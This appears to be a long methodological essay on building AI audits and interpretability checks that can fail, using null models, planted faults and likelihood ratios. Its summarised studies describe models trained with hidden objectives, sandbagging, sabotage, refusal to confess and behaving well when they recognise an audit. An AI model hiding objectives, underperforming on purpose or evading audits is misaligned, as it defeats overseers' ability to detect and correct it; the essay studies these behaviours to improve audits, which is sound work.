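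It is more useful to look for faults that would change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a search for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might fail. The most serious defeaters make the step invalid. The paper also proposes recording doubts about conditions outside the developer's control, and monitoring the system in operation to help manage those doubts.

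The concept of probative blindness applies well to AI audits, with two differences. AI developers depend more on checks made after the system exists, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training rather than design. But they can also test those checks more easily. Researchers can train a small model with a hidden objective and give it to an audit team to see whether the team finds it, as Anthropic did, whereas putting an unsafe airliner into service to test its auditors would endanger passengers.

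### Misled researchers and misled readers

Many researchers who build or evaluate these methods have stated the limits themselves, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues for NLAs and Karvonen and colleagues for SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability team has not treated its text-based monitors as a primary line of defence, despite the announcement's enthusiastic wording.

Proxies that are easy to measure have also helped the methods improve, as reconstruction did early in NLA training. NLAs might not exist if developers had waited for a perfect measure of truth. Where developers went wrong, they kept treating the proxy as a sign of progress after it had stopped correlating with what they wanted.

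Some experts misled themselves. The brain-imaging researchers selected voxels and measured correlations with the same data, then published the results in their own papers. The trial researchers equated a Shapley value near zero with no effect, whether or not that was true of their data. More careful press coverage would not have prevented either inference. Both groups needed a test that could have shown them they were wrong, such as running the analysis on noise or removing a criterion and recalculating.

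Readers of the NLA coverage had a different problem, because the caveats they needed existed but did not reach them. Clearer announcements would help, but Kaur and colleagues' study suggests that stating the limits is not enough. Their participants had a tutorial on reading the charts, yet most still could not say what the scores meant. Understanding the charts seemed to matter more than experience alone. The spike in the late thirties worried one participant with only two months' experience of machine learning, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in scrambled explanations.

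## Designing a check that can fail

Suppose a vendor offers an auditor a tool that reads a model's activations and flags models with a hidden objective, a goal the model pursues but does not reveal when asked. As evidence that the tool works, the vendor reports that it reconstructs activations with an explained variance above 0.6. A broken tool might do so too, so the auditor designs a different check in six steps:

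1. *Write down the claim.* The auditor writes, "The tool flags models with a hidden objective more often than models without one." A claim such as "the tool gives insight into models" would be too vague to test.
2. *Name the most plausible rival.* The tool might react to any model whose training has left it with odd habits, harmful or not.
3. *Predict the result under each.* If the claim is true, the tool should flag more of the models with hidden objectives. If the rival is true, it should flag harmless but odd models just as often.
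4. *Build a case where the rival is known to be true, and run the check on it.* The auditor trains 20 models to have a hidden objective and 20 to have a harmless quirk, such as ending every answer with a proverb. A tool that reacts only to odd habits could not tell the two groups apart.
5. *Fix the threshold beforehand.* The tool gives each model a score from 0 to 100, and the auditor decides that any score above 60 will count as a flag.
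6. *Report how often the check fails when it should.* The tool flags 14 of the 20 models with a planted objective and 3 of the 20 clean ones. It therefore withholds a flag from 17 of 20 clean models and misses 6 of 20 faulty ones.

Writing down the predictions can expose a useless check before anyone runs it. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors and a neuron that responds to men would behave identically on all of this text, so finding out which one the model has would take a sentence from outside it, such as one about a female doctor.

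An audit can have the same flaw. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that in some of its test runs, the AI agent may never have had an opportunity to misbehave. An agent would pass such a run whether or not it tends to misbehave.

### What 40 models can show

A flag from the auditor's tool has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7. If the auditor gives a new model a 50% chance of having a hidden objective, a flag raises this to 82%. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.35, and lowers the 50% to 26%.

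The auditor can test the vendor's metric in the same way, with 20 tools known to work and 20 deliberately broken ones. All 20 working tools pass by scoring above 0.6, but so do 19 of the broken ones. A working tool is therefore only 1.05 times as likely to pass as a broken one, and a pass raises the auditor's confidence that a tool works from 50% to 51%.

Samples of 20 leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals run from 48% to 85% for the tool's detection rate and from 5% to 36% for its false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of a flag could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 13.8, which would put the belief after a flag between 61% and 93%. With 200 models in each group and the same rates, the ratio would lie between about 3.3 and 6.6. The small sample matters less for the vendor's metric, because broken tools might pass as rarely as 76% of the time and a pass would still have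 a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

The 82% also depends on the starting figure of 50%. If only 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective, a flag raises the probability to about 4.5%. That may justify a closer look at the model, but most flags would be false alarms.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results would make a useless tool look better. Suppose the tool's scores are random. If the auditor fixes the threshold in advance so that each model has an even chance of being flagged, the tool will flag at least five more faulty models than clean ones about 8% of the time. If the auditor instead picks whichever threshold gives the largest gap, this happens 29% of the time.

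Stopping the test as soon as the results look good creates a similar problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers often watch results arrive, adjust their test sets and hunt for counterexamples. It provides confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers work this way.

*Explanation Multiplicity*, for example, tested how often two defensible analyses of the same network lead to different claims about its circuit. The paper registered a threshold of 20% before running the test. The claims differed in 73% of pairs, with about 48% of the analyses attributing the behaviour to early layers and 44% to late ones. Because they set the threshold first, the researchers could not have chosen it after seeing the results to make the disagreement look large.

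### Choosing a null model

The auditor's 20 clean models are null models. The best-known null in brain imaging is a dead salmon that researchers put in an MRI scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, some voxels appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

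*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations looked significant when the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing.

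The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- *Estimation error:* the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the analysis omits a correction for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification:* even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability:* several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch:* the researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another.

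The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with mismatch, since finding sentiment in the activations with a probe does not show that the network computes it. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models catch many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which is the deepest of the four problems according to the paper.

Researchers can build many kinds of null, and each tests a different rival.

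| Null model | Rival hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The result comes from the input and the architecture |
| Random weights after the word embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One block of layers reinitialised | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | The result does not depend on particular neurons or directions |
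| Shuffled labels | The analysis can fit any set of labels |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The result appears before the network learns the behaviour |

To turn such a comparison into a test, the paper runs the same analysis on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the nulls, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With 20 nulls, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

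The choice of null can change the conclusion. In a larger experiment on film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

In a third experiment, researchers tried to predict the coordinates of places from activations of the language model Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, so beating chance at a later layer would not show that the network had computed anything about geography. The researchers therefore kept the embeddings and randomised everything after them, which reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained network's final layers explained clearly more than the randomised ones, which is evidence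 that training the later layers added something.

Some nulls are useless for a particular method. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so it scores the same on rotated activations as on the originals, whatever the network has learned. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found a related fault in a standard score for the similarity of two networks' activations. Randomly rotating a proposed mapping from one network to the other did not change the score, because the score is computed without the mapping.

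#### Nulls that are too easy to beat

A null that differs too much from the real test makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a method that picks the right answer from 100 options 90% of the time. If it would pick the right answer only 1% of the time when the claim is false, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 90. But a control that switches the method off would show that 1% even if the answers had leaked into the method's training data. If a leak produced right answers 30% of the time when the claim is false, the true ratio would be 3.

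*Null Controls* shows how much a test can miss even when it rejects easy nulls. The researchers labelled each SAE entry with the word most over-represented among the tokens that followed when the entry was active, and accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all 16 nulls, which included random directions and entries that were almost never active. The researchers then deleted each accepted entry's contribution and checked whether the network got worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. It did for 45% of the entries, compared with 0.5% of control entries that were active about as often and as strongly.

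Some of the remaining 55% may have had correct labels, because the deletion test could have missed real effects. To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran the test on directions that, by their calculations, should affect the word. In the smaller of two language models, the test detected 90% of them. In the larger model, these positive controls often had the wrong effect, so failing the test there is only weak evidence that a label is wrong.

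Even a random control can contain a signal. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) studied tools that rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. The researchers had registered a control that replaced the features' learned scores with random ones. Each line took the highest score among the features connected to it, and the highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. The line scores therefore almost perfectly tracked the number of features per line (rank correlation 0.97). The researchers reported the control as planned and added another that shuffled the learned scores among the features.

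Using several nulls gives some protection. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* screened 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, and at least 15 showed large effects that vanished under stricter nulls. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) assigns each control to one alternative explanation and applies the controls in sequence, so a claim that fails an early one needs no further tests. Passing every control rules out only the alternatives that the controls cover.

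### Planting a fault

Null models show how often a tool raises a false alarm. To find out how often it detects a real fault, researchers need models with known faults, so they usually plant the faults themselves.

Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They planted the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the same kind as in the NLA audit, and gave the model to four human teams who did not know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The test included no clean model, so it could not show how often a team would report a hidden objective that was not there.

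Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added clean models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of ability. It trained three others to be harmless but look suspicious, for example by switching languages or overusing double negatives. The team had to prove that the sandbaggers were hiding ability by showing that a secret password raised their scores by at least 10 percentage points.

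The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate, without knowing which models were sandbagging. It flagged one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models. If the game had included only the sandbaggers, the blue team would have seemed to detect half of them, but because it also flagged every harmless model, its flags gave no reason to suspect a model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate an error rate. They also warn that finding methods that work after the answers are known is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

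Human teams are expensive and can play a game only once. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models for AI agents to audit. They planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and made four versions of each. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

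An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Adding the most helpful tool, which wrote many opening passages for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that inspect activations raised success on the easiest type from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest type, agents did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone. A benchmark made only of the easiest type would have favoured tools that fail on harder models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such a benchmark could build "false confidence".

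They also found that a tool can reveal the right evidence without improving the audit. When an agent audited a model that cheats at impossible programming tasks, an SAE pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Scoring only the SAE's output would have overestimated its value.

#### Checking that the fault is there

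The planted ground truth can itself be wrong, because a model may not reliably show the behaviour planted in it. Before using a smaller set of AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened passed.

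In the invented example, suppose the training failed on 4 of the 20 "faulty" models and the tool flagged none of those 4. The tool's detection rate would then be 14 out of 16, or 88%, instead of 70%. An auditor who had not checked the models would have counted four correct answers as mistakes.

The clean models need the same care. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two that were not. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right 1 time in 32.

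Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Average misalignment scores did not separate the other two from the two harmless models, which were also more erratic than the commercial version of Claude. If the researchers had used that version as the baseline, the scores would have distinguished all three saboteurs from it. But they would have flagged the harmless models too, so this easier comparison would have hidden the agent's difficulty in telling saboteurs from harmless models.

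#### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of extra training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small, readable part of the network, which may make the fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' test also made no attempt to hide. A high detection rate on planted faults may therefore be close to the best a tool can achieve. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A sample this small is compatible with a rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, even for planted faults.

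Auditors can also test a method on natural behaviours that another method has already found. Kane and colleagues train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, and predict that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up faster. An earlier search through many prompts found that a Qwen model sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5% of the weights, the model showed 64% as much false reporting as after full training, and neither of the other two behaviours.

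The separation disappears if too few or too many weights are trained, and the right share to train varies between behaviours. An auditor would therefore have to fix the share in advance or correct for trying several. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the audit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often audit conversations passed for real use. The average rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the unrealistic audits had probably not hidden much cheating in this case.

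### Predicting what a change will do

An explanation of a natural behaviour can't be checked against a known correct answer, but it can still make predictions about changes that nobody has tried. Rival explanations have to predict different results for those changes. *Dead Salmons* describes a network with two internal units, A and B, which both copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both match the network on every input, and deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged.

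If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that B alone produces the output predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that A alone produces the output in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units remains. In a large network, however, researchers seldom know in advance which change will distinguish between competing explanations.

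Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, generated such predictions on a large scale. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, proposed a cause and tested it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although they did not set a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

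The researchers then asked whether interpretability tools help a language model predict the effects of these edits. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The investigating agent had selected all the ineffective edits as worth trying, so the predictor could not succeed just by dismissing silly suggestions.

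SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) had helped to find planted behaviours in earlier studies, but none of them improved on a predictor given only the conversation. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three developers. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

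Comparing the tools with a simple baseline helps show whether they contributed to a success. A predictor with an NLA might be right most of the time even if the NLA contributed nothing. Similarly, a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of a text came close to a real NLA's score. The baseline has to be a serious attempt, because a tool can beat a badly prompted model without adding anything that a better prompt would not.

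Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, so the result does not prove that the tools work only on planted faults. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with another prompt. If so, no tool that only reads activations could do well on this test, however accurately it described them.

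An auditor can test a text explanation by changing one claim at a time, as Dingeto did. This tests a particular sentence, whereas an overall score tests only the average. The method needs positive controls and a check on the edits.

### Evaluators that already know the answer

An evaluator judging whether a tool's explanation is right can agree with the tool because both learned the same thing elsewhere. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 investigate six circuits already described in published papers. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

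Claude showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues, so a match with the published answer was weaker evidence of good research than it appeared. A simpler system that received all the experimental results at once and could not design its own experiments did about as well as the agent.

The published answers were not always right either. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 other texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them. A tool that reported this accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

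Evaluators from the same model family can share blind spots as well as answers. *Probing agent overeagerness* used the same DeepSeek model as the auditor and every judge, and one of its three target models was also from DeepSeek. The paper warns that its results for that target may reflect a preference for models from the same family. Using a judge from another developer helps, but models from different families still make many of the same mistakes, as the panels of graders showed. Planted faults are safer in this respect if researchers invent them after the evaluator's training ends.

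#### When a check becomes a target

Developers will want to pass a good check, and tuning a tool to pass it makes the result less informative. Suppose the vendor obtains the auditor's 40 models and adjusts the tool until it flags all 20 faulty ones and none of the clean ones. The new score is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on other models, because the tool may only have learned to recognise those 40. The auditor would need new models, preferably with different objectives and training methods.

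Šekrst and Geld define an independent check as one that the tool's training could never have adapted to. By this standard, a check can stop being independent even if nobody changes it. This happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training and the NLA's descriptions became vague.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping some checks out of training. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models, leaving 44 that played no part in the design. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an AI agent designed prediction models to be easy for GPT-4o to interpret. The researchers later had GPT-5.4 score 41 of the new and older prediction models, and its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore not specific to GPT-4o, although two models from one developer are not fully independent.

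### What to report

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers state what behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, and what kinds of explanation they considered. They should report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies, and which nulls the explanation outperformed. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them instead of picking one. Finally, they should say whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which rival explanations have not been ruled out.

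A useful report on the invented tool would give the four counts (14, 6, 3 and 17), the intervals around the rates, and the method used to train the models. It would also say what the test left out. The results on clean models rule out the explanation that the tool reacts to any odd habit, but not the explanation that it detects the training method used to plant the objectives.

Mistakes in running the check belong in the report too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways a benchmark audit can go wrong without any visible sign, all of which occurred in a single case study. The researchers introduced one of the faults while repairing another. They ask auditors to publish a history of the errors they found in their own work, because a clean number from a broken audit looks the same as one from a sound audit.

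### Whether severe tests would discard useful early tools

New tools are often crude, and a demanding test might reject one that would have become useful, especially when the sample is small. If a tool flags 10 of 20 faulty models and 4 of 20 clean ones, its likelihood ratio is 2.5, which is good enough to help decide where to look first. But the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 6.7, so a rule that the interval must exclude 1 would reject the tool.

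An inconclusive result should not count as a failure. The procedure is for measuring what a tool's output is worth, and a weak tool can still have a use that fits its measured strength. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. When an NLA's descriptions led researchers to mismatched training examples, the researchers could look at the examples directly, so they did not need to know how often such descriptions are right.

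Error rates matter much more when nobody will follow up on a tool's results. A team that clears a model for release because a tool found no faults needs to know how often the tool misses them. A tool can be ready to generate leads while still being years away from supporting a release decision.

Null models often take little extra work. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining, and a researcher can often reuse stored activations. Planted faults take more work, since someone has to train the models and check them, but AuditBench's models are public and other teams can reuse them.

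Early tools can also do harm that shows up only when auditors with the tool are compared to auditors without it. One of the AuditBench tools altered the target model's activations to make it more honest. Agents with this tool found the hidden behaviour 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for agents without it. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the agents spent their time investigating them.
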